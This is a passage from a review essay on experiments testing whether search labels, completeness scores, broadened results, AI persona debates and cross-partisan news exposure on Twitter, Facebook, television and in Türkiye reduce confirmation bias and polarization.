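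This may not be an improvement, because the top four results on the balanced pages were all neutral. People who saw plain results mostly clicked those, while people who saw labels clicked fewer of them and more of the partisan ones. The index is 0 for someone who reads three neutral articles that each set out both sides, and 0.69 for someone who reads one article for and one against. The second person scores higher, although the first may well have learned more.

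Cau and Tintarev repeated the test with rankings that varied more and no longer always put neutral results on top. The average index was 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without, but the difference was not significant at their corrected threshold of 0.006 (p = 0.026). It became significant when they excluded the 19% of participants who had clicked nothing.

That second analysis is less trustworthy than the first because the labels may have influenced who clicked. If so, the people left in the two groups are no longer comparable. Wu and colleagues made the same exclusion from the start, so their result has the same weakness.

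When results were labelled, Cau and Tintarev's participants clicked less on neutral results and more on results that matched their views. Labels help people find pages that support their own view as well as pages that oppose it. For example, a coffee drinker who wants reassurance no longer has to guess from the titles which pages will provide it.

In the original test, attitudes moved by a little over one point whether or not the page had labels. Both teams used only results that the software had labelled correctly. The software scored 0.72 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification accuracy when tested on held-back results, so some labels on a real page would be wrong.

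### A score for what one has missed

Labels describe the results on the page but not those further down. Khanna (2025), in *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, tested a score that shows people how complete their information is. Of these experiments, this is perhaps the closest to a humility prompt, since the score reminds people how much they haven't seen.

The software turns the text of each result into a vector, a list of numbers that works like an arrow, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then compares the results a person has viewed with everything the search returned:

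completeness after n results = cos(C, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the vectors of the first n results, and C is a weighted sum of the vectors of all the results. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. For trending Google searches in North America, the first ten results scored about 62% on average.

In the experiment, 876 American adults spent half an hour searching on patriotism, immigration, abortion, traditional values and gun laws. The search tool showed the score to a randomly chosen half of them. On average, the lowest result they clicked was about six places further down the list than the lowest result the others clicked, but they did not click on significantly more results overall.

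Participants also answered a questionnaire on open-minded thinking. Those who had seen the score were not significantly more open-minded overall (a difference of 0.076 standard deviations). They did 0.212 standard deviations better on one of the four subscales, resistance to facts, and this difference remains significant after correcting for the number of subscales (p = 0.003). However, this subscale measures agreement with general statements, such as that beliefs should always change in response to new evidence. A person can agree with that after half an hour of reminders and still not change a belief about guns. The paper also reports an impossible p-value of 1.302 for another subscale, which suggests some carelessness in the reporting.

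The score compares what a person has viewed with the results of that person's own query, a flaw that matters more for narrow searches. If nearly all results for "benefits of caffeine" are favourable, a coffee drinker could read only favourable pages and still get a high score. The people who most need a different query would then see a high score and feel reassured.

### Broadening the results

The remedies so far rely on searchers to find opposing views themselves. Leung and Urminsky also tried showing them those views directly. In four experiments, people wrote their own queries for a search engine or chatbot built by the researchers, who secretly varied how broad the responses were.

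The first of these had 333 participants, who searched for caffeine's health effects. Each typed a query, then saw ten Google results for either that query or a replacement: "caffeine health benefits", "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw the benefits results rated caffeine highest, followed by those who saw the results for both risks and benefits. Those who saw the risks results or the results for their own query rated it lowest.

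The table covers the other three. The d values follow from the reported test statistics.

| Topic and tool | People | Average rating with own results | Average rating with broader results | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking ability and age, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
| Thinking ability and age, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

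In the two experiments on ageing, participants looked up how thinking ability changes with age, and higher ratings mean a more positive view of ageing. Leung and Urminsky ran the first during the debate over whether President Biden was too old to lead, but did not mention him, to keep party loyalty from influencing the answers. The broad page in that experiment combined positive and negative results about ageing.

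In the smaller caffeine experiment, the broader page alternated the top results for the person's own query with those for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The search tool broke down during the experiment, and Leung and Urminsky could not recruit as many people as planned, so they no longer count the study as preregistered. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.036).

In the chatbot experiment, Leung and Urminsky kept each person's query the same and changed only the instructions to ChatGPT. They told it to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced answer with pros, cons and several viewpoints, with a limit of about 250 words in both cases. They note that instructions like these may be easier to apply on a large scale than changes to a search engine's ranking.

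In all four experiments, people found the broader response about as useful and relevant as the narrow one. This matters because a search engine is unlikely to adopt a change that annoys its users. But each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though people often say they want balanced information and then don't look for it.

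The changes in belief are harder to interpret. Leung and Urminsky describe them as more belief updating, but the table only compares group averages after the search. If confirmation bias in queries were the only problem, people would find too much evidence for what they already believed about caffeine. Broader results should then bring the beliefs of caffeine's supporters and critics closer together, and the overall average might not change.

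The average did move, and always upwards. One possible reason is that most people share a negative expectation, for example that thinking gets worse with age, and word their queries accordingly. Another is that the web pages themselves tend to be negative. Leung and Urminsky found that the most common Google searches about caffeine returned more negative results than a broad query did. Broader results may therefore have corrected a slant that affected everyone, whatever they believed beforehand. The earlier experiment in which some people had to google a broad query is better evidence that breadth weakens the influence of prior beliefs, though most of the gap between people with different beliefs remained.

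A shift in the average also doesn't show that beliefs became more accurate. Caffeine has no agreed correct rating on a scale from 1 to 7, so the experiment couldn't measure whether 4.72 is closer to the truth than 4.22. Researchers would need questions with known answers to test accuracy. They could find out whether the change lasts only by asking again a few weeks later, after participants had gone back to their usual queries.

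Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than changing the searcher. That may well be true, but no experiment compared the two directly. The question about the opposite query cut a large gap roughly in half, a respectable result for one question. The main advantage of broader results is that they don't depend on the searcher's effort or attention.

### A debate between AI personas

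A chatbot can also present opposing viewpoints as a conversation. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system in which GPT-4 plays several characters who debate a question. For instance, a space scientist might argue for colonising space and an environmentalist against it. Users could edit the characters, add new ones and start further rounds of debate.

The experiment had 40 participants aged 18 to 34. Each explored four topics with the debate system and four with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that sorts web arguments by side. ArgumentSearch is a demanding comparison because it already shows both sides clearly. An eye tracker recorded what participants looked at.

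With the debate system, people spent about 16% more time looking at arguments against their own view than at arguments for it, after adjusting for text length. With ArgumentSearch, the difference was about 10% and not statistically significant. Shi and colleagues conclude that the debate system is better at reducing confirmation bias, but they did not test whether the two results differ from each other, and with so few people the gap might be due to chance. As in Garrett's study of news readers, people may also look longer at opposing arguments to find flaws in them.

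The effect on beliefs is even less certain. People changed their position in 37.5% of the debate sessions and about 32% of the ArgumentSearch sessions, which is not a significant difference. Familiarity with the topic mattered more, with each extra point on a five-point scale cutting the odds of a change by almost half.

The direction of change did differ. After debates, people became less supportive in 24.4% of sessions and more supportive in 13.1%. With ArgumentSearch, the figures were about 12% and 20%. Shi and colleagues describe this as weaker conviction in people's initial beliefs, but "supportive" here means supportive of the proposal under debate. An opponent of space colonies who became more opposed would count as less supportive. The figures therefore show that debates made people less supportive of the proposals, perhaps because the critics in them argued well, but not that people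 moved away from their initial beliefs.

In interviews, many participants said they liked to include expert characters because they trusted them to provide facts and evidence. But GPT-4 wrote the lines for every character, so an "aerospace engineer" in the debate knew no more than a "concerned parent". A weak argument could therefore become more persuasive just because it was assigned to an expert character.

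### When balance lends credit to a false claim

A debate system that gives every question two sides will also find an expert to defend a false claim. Broader search results can mislead in the same way. A reader who sees five pages on each side may conclude that informed people are evenly split, even if almost all the evidence is on one side.

Leung and Urminsky concede that someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need broader results. They also expect mixed effects on topics with a lot of misinformation, such as where Barack Obama was born. Broader results would show some people more false claims and others fewer, depending on what they typed.

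The effect of broadening search results depends on the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching for a false rumour in a believer's words returns eight supportive pages out of ten, and a neutral search returns one. If the engine always showed five pages on each side, the believer would see fewer false pages, but the neutral searcher would see five instead of one. If it alternated each person's results with those of the neutral query, the believer would see four or five and the neutral searcher would still see one. The second method reduces the believer's exposure about as much, with little increase for the neutral searcher, provided that the added query really is neutral. A query such as "evidence for and against the rumour" could again show neutral searchers more false pages.

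One reply to the objection is to give each side space in proportion to its evidence. If 19 out of 20 good studies agree, at least nine of the ten results should agree with them. But the evidence is hard to measure. Counting web pages doesn't work, since many of them copy each other, and counting studies gives a small, careless one the same weight as a large trial. A person or an AI model has to judge quality, and users then depend on that judgement. Even so, proportional space seems better than equal space, which also implies a judgement about the evidence, and often a worse one.

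Another reply is to balance results only for questions that are still open. Whether coffee is good for you is an open question, partly because people differ in how much they value alertness and sleep, but it is settled that caffeine can keep you awake. A single topic often contains both kinds of question. Whether 15-minute cities are good policy is open, but whether they are a secret plot is not, and some of the Google summaries described earlier confused the two.

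A search engine that treats a question as settled too early hides a minority view that may turn out to be right. Showing the doubtful claim together with the reason most experts reject it would partly solve this problem. The experiments on repetition support putting the correction right beside the claim, since specific cues worked in those experiments and general warnings did not.

Leung and Urminsky's experiments don't show how much harm false balance would do, because the researchers chose topics with respectable evidence on both sides. The unchanged ratings of usefulness are still a concern, because if people don't notice when a search engine adds good evidence from the other side, they may not notice when it adds bad evidence either.

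## Recommending other viewpoints: laboratory and field experiments

A diverse-viewpoint recommendation is a search tool or feed's suggestion of items that express viewpoints the user does not hold or has not encountered. Broadening a results page changes what someone sees during a single search, whereas a news feed can suggest opposing material every day for months. The longer exposure gives other viewpoints more time to change a belief and lets researchers see whether the change lasts. Researchers have tested such recommendations in laboratories. They have also altered people's Twitter and Facebook feeds for weeks, as well as their evening television.

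Recommending opposing material may lead people to see and read more of it, learn facts from it, change their minds about an issue, or dislike their opponents less. A recommendation can have some of these effects without the others. For example, someone can learn that a politician handled a crisis badly and still agree with all of that politician's policies.

### Recommendations that contradict the user

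Most recommender systems suggest more of what a user already likes. Schwind and Buder (2012), in *Reducing confirmation bias and evaluation bias*, studied recommendations that contradict the user's preference. Their chapter *The Case for Preference-Inconsistent Recommendations* presents such recommendations as a way to help students think critically. By that standard, a student who reads the opposing case carefully and keeps their original view still benefits. Schwind and Buder also treat one-sided selection and one-sided evaluation as separate biases. A recommendation acts directly only on selection.

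Some people don't want articles that challenge their views at all. In *Presenting diverse political opinions* (2010), Munson and Resnick examined how readers' satisfaction with a collection of political opinion pieces depended on the number of pieces that supported or challenged their views. They found that some readers were diversity-seeking and others were challenge-averse. A feed that adds the same opposing items for everyone may therefore please some users and drive others away.

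*Beyond the filter bubble* (Liao and Fu, 2013) tested whether the situation matters as well as the person. *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions* (Liao, 2016) gives the details. Twenty-eight people explored eight controversial questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, on pages that listed the arguments for each side in separate columns. Before each question, half of the participants saw a threatening picture that favoured neither side. For the question of whether violent video games make young people more violent, the picture showed a badly injured teenager.

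The pictures led people to open more agreeing than opposing items, but only on topics they cared little about. On topics they found interesting or important, they read both sides about equally even with the pictures. Without the pictures, they showed no clear preference for agreeing items on either kind of topic, perhaps because the two columns made both sides easy to reach.

This seems to conflict with Hart and colleagues' finding that people choose more one-sidedly on issues tied to their values. But Liao's measure of involvement combined how much a topic touched a person's values with how much they wanted to learn about it, because the two were highly correlated (r = 0.84). People's wish to learn may have offset any tendency to defend their views.

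Balanced reading did not make people easier to persuade. On topics they cared about, participants judged opposing arguments more harshly, and their attitudes changed less. Attitudes became milder on both kinds of topic, but the experiment had no group that read nothing, so some of this change may have occurred because strong first ratings usually soften when people rate again. The sample was also very small. If the result for threat holds up, an alarming photo beside a recommended article on caffeine could lead a casual reader to return to articles they agree with.

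### A month of opposing tweets

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports the field experiment behind much of the worry that exposure to opposing views backfires. In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 1,652 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. Republicans got an account that retweeted 24 messages a day from liberal politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups, and Democrats got a conservative equivalent. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

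Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the month, and their answers placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 of a point more conservative than those who did not (p = 0.008). Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 of a point more liberal than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported test statistics imply that the difference between the parties' reactions just misses statistical significance, so the experiment does not clearly show that Republicans react differently from Democrats.

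The figure of 0.12 is an average over everyone who received the offer, including the 43% of Republicans who turned it down. Bail and colleagues also estimate the effect on people who complied. It was 0.19 of a point for Republicans who followed the account all month, 0.31 for those who answered some of the weekly questions correctly, and 0.60 for those who answered all of them. This looks like a stronger reaction to a larger dose, but it mostly follows from the method of calculation:

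effect on those who complied = average effect of the offer / share who complied

A stricter definition of compliance counts fewer people as compliers, so the estimated effect on them is larger. Of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group, 53 answered every question correctly, and dividing 0.12 by 53/316 gives about 0.7, close to the 0.60 from the full statistical model. But the division assumes that the offer had no effect on anyone else, which is hard to believe of people who followed the account for a month and got one question wrong. The smaller estimate of 0.12 is therefore more reliable.

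Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause. The accounts mostly shared messages from prominent people, who tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters, and Republicans may have disliked hearing from elites. They may also have reacted to seeing more political content of any kind.

### Opposing outlets on Facebook

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, used a much gentler intervention and a far larger sample. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times. Another third saw buttons for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and the rest saw none. Nobody was paid to subscribe, and subscribers could ignore the posts. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second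 survey. A browser extension recorded the feeds and news browsing of 1,835 participants.

People were fairly willing to hear from the other side. When Levy offered participants opposing outlets, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered agreeing outlets. Over the next two weeks, the offer raised visits to the opposing outlets' websites by 79%, from 1.7 to about 3. People in the control group visited the equivalent outlets on their own side about 13 times. Participants clicked on posts from newly added outlets as readily as on other news posts in the same position in the feed. Much of their one-sided reading therefore seems to have come from what Facebook showed them rather than from actively avoiding opposing views.

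Facebook also showed participants fewer posts from the opposing outlets. Offering people opposing outlets added 31 posts from those outlets to the average feed over two weeks, while offering agreeing outlets added 64. This was partly because people subscribed to fewer opposing outlets and spent less time on Facebook after subscribing to them, but the ranking algorithm contributed too. *The Facebook filter bubble* (American Economic Association, 2021) explains that a liberal who subscribes to MSNBC sees more of its posts than a liberal who subscribes to Fox News sees of Fox's.

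The effect shrank at each step from exposure to belief. Levy compared people who received liberal offers with people who received conservative ones, and expressed the difference as a share of the ordinary gap between liberals and conservatives. The offers changed the slant of the news in people's feeds by 36% of that gap, and the slant of the news sites they visited by 14%. On an index of 20 questions about political issues and figures in the news at the time, the difference was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.8% of the gap.

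Feelings towards the other party did change, but only slightly. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of hostility than people offered agreeing ones. If hostility follows a bell curve, a random person from the first group would be less hostile than a random person from the second about 51% of the time. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, was 0.58 of a degree smaller in the first group. Among Americans overall, that gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on the sample.

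Levy thinks the opposing outlets reduced hostility, not that the agreeing outlets increased it. The evidence for this is weaker because it depends on comparisons with the control group, whose members were more likely to complete the second survey (49% versus 46%).

*The consequences of online partisan media* (Guess, Barberá and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller trial with a panel of 1,037 Americans. The researchers offered participants incentives to make a partisan news site their browser's home page and follow it on Facebook. The trial found no change in opinions or feelings.

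*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 American users. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook showed some of them about a third less content from like-minded sources, instead of adding content. These users saw more from opposing sources and less uncivil language. But the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

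### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, changed the news people watched much more drastically. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and hardly any CNN. The 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that 92% identified as Republican. All had said they were willing to watch CNN for money.

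Broockman and Kalla paid one group $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks from the end of August 2020, and paid a second group nothing for watching. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* gives the group sizes as 304 paid and 459 unpaid. The paid group took quizzes to check whether they had watched, and got an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions right. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

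That month, CNN concentrated on the pandemic and voting by mail, while Fox concentrated on racial protests. Three days after the payments stopped, people who had watched CNN were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in votes. They were also more likely to doubt that Donald Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies, and they rated the pandemic as a more important issue than the control group did.

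Their political attitudes changed less. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla report that ratings of Trump fell by about 3 points on a feeling thermometer, with no effect on how people voted. Attitudes to race, policing and climate change stayed largely the same. After two months, most participants had stopped watching CNN, and their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started.

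People in the experiment who watched more CNN also watched less Fox, so their opinions may have changed because they heard new claims from CNN or because they heard Fox's claims less often. Viewers learned things from CNN that Fox had left out, but watching only CNN for a month would have left them with other gaps. Broockman and Kalla found that CNN was less likely than Fox to report Trump's successes, such as the agreements between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

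### Seven months in Türkiye

The longest of these trials, *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025), recruited 4,720 people in 2021 and 2022 in Türkiye, where the government influences most mainstream news. It randomly assigned most of them to a control group or to a news outlet from the other side of politics. For seven months, participants with an assigned outlet followed it on social media, received its top headlines weekly through an app and could win rewards in monthly quizzes about its stories.

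Both groups' views moved towards those of the outlets they read. Government supporters who received anti-government news rated the ruling party, the AKP, 0.14 of a point lower on a five-point scale, and the share who intended to vote for it fell by 6 percentage points. They became less certain how to vote, but no more likely to vote for the opposition. Government opponents who received pro-government news rated the AKP 0.19 of a point higher, and the share who intended to vote for it rose by 5 percentage points. More than a year after the trial, only the effect of pro-government news on people's views of the parties remained.

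Bowles and colleagues describe these changes as moderation because each group moved towards the other side. But a recommendation that broadens someone's reading can persuade them of something worse. Among people with weaker party loyalties, pro-government news also reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations.

### Which outcomes moved

| Trial | Reading or viewing | Knowledge | Political views | Feelings towards opponents |
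|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing accounts on Twitter, one month | 57% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats took up the offer | Not a main outcome | Republicans slightly more conservative, Democrats no clear change | Not a main outcome |
| Opposing outlets on Facebook, two months | Visits up 79% | Not a main outcome | No detectable change | Very slightly warmer |
| Less like-minded content on Facebook, three months | More from opposing sources | No detectable change in belief in false claims | No detectable change | No detectable change |
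| CNN for Fox viewers, one month | 5.8 hours of CNN a week | Learned what CNN covered | Milder on topics CNN covered, gone after two months | No fall in hostility |
| Opposing outlets in Türkiye, seven months | Up, and still up a year later | Not a main outcome | Closer to the other side, lasting a year for pro-government news | Warmer after four months, no difference after seven |

Every trial changed what people read, which is the easiest outcome to change. The evidence on knowledge comes mainly from the television experiment, where people learned about the topics CNN covered.

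The results for political views and feelings seem to conflict, partly because the studies define the two differently. On Facebook, feelings changed but views did not, while in Türkiye, views changed and the change in feelings did not last. Levy counts warmth towards a party as a feeling, whereas Bowles and colleagues count liking for a party as a political view and hostility between the two sides' supporters as a feeling. By Levy's definition, some of the change in Türkiye would count as warmer feelings towards opponents.

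The trials also had mixed results on whether people come to trust a source by using it. Participants in Türkiye came to trust their assigned outlets more, which could help explain why the effects on their political views became clear only towards the end of the seven months. The Fox viewers came to doubt that Fox would report something bad about Trump, but their opinion of CNN stayed the same. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) reports an experiment in which people used an online news portal for a week. Democrats whose feed included outlets from the other side became less convinced that Fox News was unfair, but Republicans did not change their minds about MSNBC.

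### Do opposing views backfire?

A backfire effect occurs when people shown an opposing view move further away from it. The idea became popular through experiments in which correcting a false belief seemed to strengthen it, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Bail and colleagues note that two later studies failed to replicate that result. Guess and Coppock likewise found, in an experiment on the death penalty, that supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

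None of the other field trials found a lasting backfire. Levy checked whether an average effect of zero hid some people moving towards the new outlets and others moving away, and found no sign that liberals or conservatives reacted against them. The Fox viewers moved towards CNN's account despite starting with a low opinion of CNN.

In Türkiye, government opponents who received pro-government news became somewhat more negative about the AKP in the first four months, so researchers would have found a backfire if the trial had ended then. By the end of the trial, these opponents had become more positive about the party than the control group.

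The Twitter result could still be correct for the people and messages that Bail and colleagues studied. Levy suggests that opposing politicians and commentators may annoy people more than opposing news outlets do, and that people react differently when someone pays them to keep looking. Payment alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Broockman and Kalla also paid their participants, nearly all of them Republicans, and saw the opposite reaction. The difference between a politician's tweets and an hour of news seems a more promising explanation.

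None of these trials repeated the Twitter experiment exactly, so they don't refute it. Chance could explain its result, but not especially well, because the p-value was low and the researchers had predicted that conservatives would be more likely to react this way. The general claim that opposing views backfire has much weaker support. It rests on a shift of 0.12 points in one party on one platform, and the larger or longer trials found shifts in the opposite direction or no effect.

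### Why the effects are larger in the laboratory

Leung and Urminsky changed opinions about caffeine by about a standard deviation with a single search, while two months of new subscriptions had no detectable effect on political opinions. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in almost everything that affects how much opinions change.

Laboratory participants often see only the experimenter's material. Levy's Facebook experiment added 31 posts to an average feed of 2,335, about 1.3% of what people saw, or roughly two posts a day. The average also includes people who never subscribed to anything. The Fox viewers, who swapped hours of television, had far more exposure and changed more.

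A subscription is also an imprecise way to deliver an opposing viewpoint, since an outlet publishes many articles that its critics would not object to. Levy scored the slant of whole outlets, as most such studies do. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model on expert ratings to score about a million articles individually. A measure like this could show how much of the news in a subscriber's feed actually leans the other way.

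Firm opinions reduce the effect further, and a reasonable person with a firm opinion should move less. An opposing article with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 should lower a person's confidence in a claim from 50% to 33%, but from 95% only to about 90%. Many search experiments recruit people without strong views, whereas regular Fox viewers in an election year have already heard a good deal of evidence, even if much of it came from one side. The small changes among these viewers therefore don't prove that they are closed-minded.

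In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even in this controlled setting, slanted recommendations had limited effects on views about gun control and the minimum wage. The weak results of field experiments therefore can't be due only to small doses and long delays. Participants in these experiments chose which videos to watch, and many probably already had opinions on gun control.

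The choice of questions also matters. In search experiments, people answer questions about the exact topic they have just read about. Bail and colleagues asked about ten general policy statements, which the tweets may or may not have mentioned. In the television experiment, the changes concerned what CNN had covered, and views on climate change barely moved. Levy's questions covered issues in the news at the time, so the choice of questions explains his result less well.

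Laboratory experiments also measure opinions within minutes, while people in a field trial spend the following weeks with their usual friends and news. Their opinions have more time to drift back, and what they hear in the meantime mostly supports their old views.

All of these trials concern party politics, where people have held their opinions for a long time and often share them with their social circle. A coffee drinker has less at stake, so an app that recommended a few critical articles on caffeine each week might change the drinker's mind more than Levy's subscriptions changed participants' political opinions, but none of these field trials tested a topic like caffeine.

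### What the trials imply about repetition

If people adopt the viewpoint they see most often, changing what they see for long enough should change their beliefs. The television experiment fits this account well, since beliefs moved on the topics that CNN kept covering and reverted when people went back to Fox. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite channel's coverage continually "replenishes" partisan beliefs, so its influence depends on people continuing to watch.

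But the Fox viewers also heard facts that were new to them, and hearing a relevant fact once can change a person's mind. Broockman and Kalla's own explanation relies on this new information. The viewers' return to their earlier opinions also has more than one possible explanation. Fox may have repeated its claims until they seemed true again, or the viewers may have forgotten what they learned from CNN. Because most of them stopped watching CNN, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

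The results in Türkiye are harder to explain by repetition. Assigning people to anti-government outlets increased their reported exposure to such outlets by 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for pro-government outlets. Yet the anti-government news had the smaller effect, when it should have had the larger and more lasting one if the number of encounters mattered most. Bowles and colleagues attribute the success of the pro-government outlets to their wider range of stories, which participants found more informative and entertaining. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it suggests that what an outlet publishes can matter more than how often people see it.

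Levy's result is also evidence against a strong version of the repetition account, in which any regular exposure gradually shifts opinions toward the views people see. It is less informative about a weaker version, because he asked participants for their opinions, not for truth ratings of particular claims from the posts, and two extra posts a day may not have repeated any single claim very often.

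Repeated political messages may not have a cumulative effect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and commentators have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure and accumulate over several. Both may be true, but then the outcome depends on timing. If each effect fades before the next message arrives, a reader who sees one opposing article a month will be persuaded a little each time but hold the same view at the end of the year as at the start.
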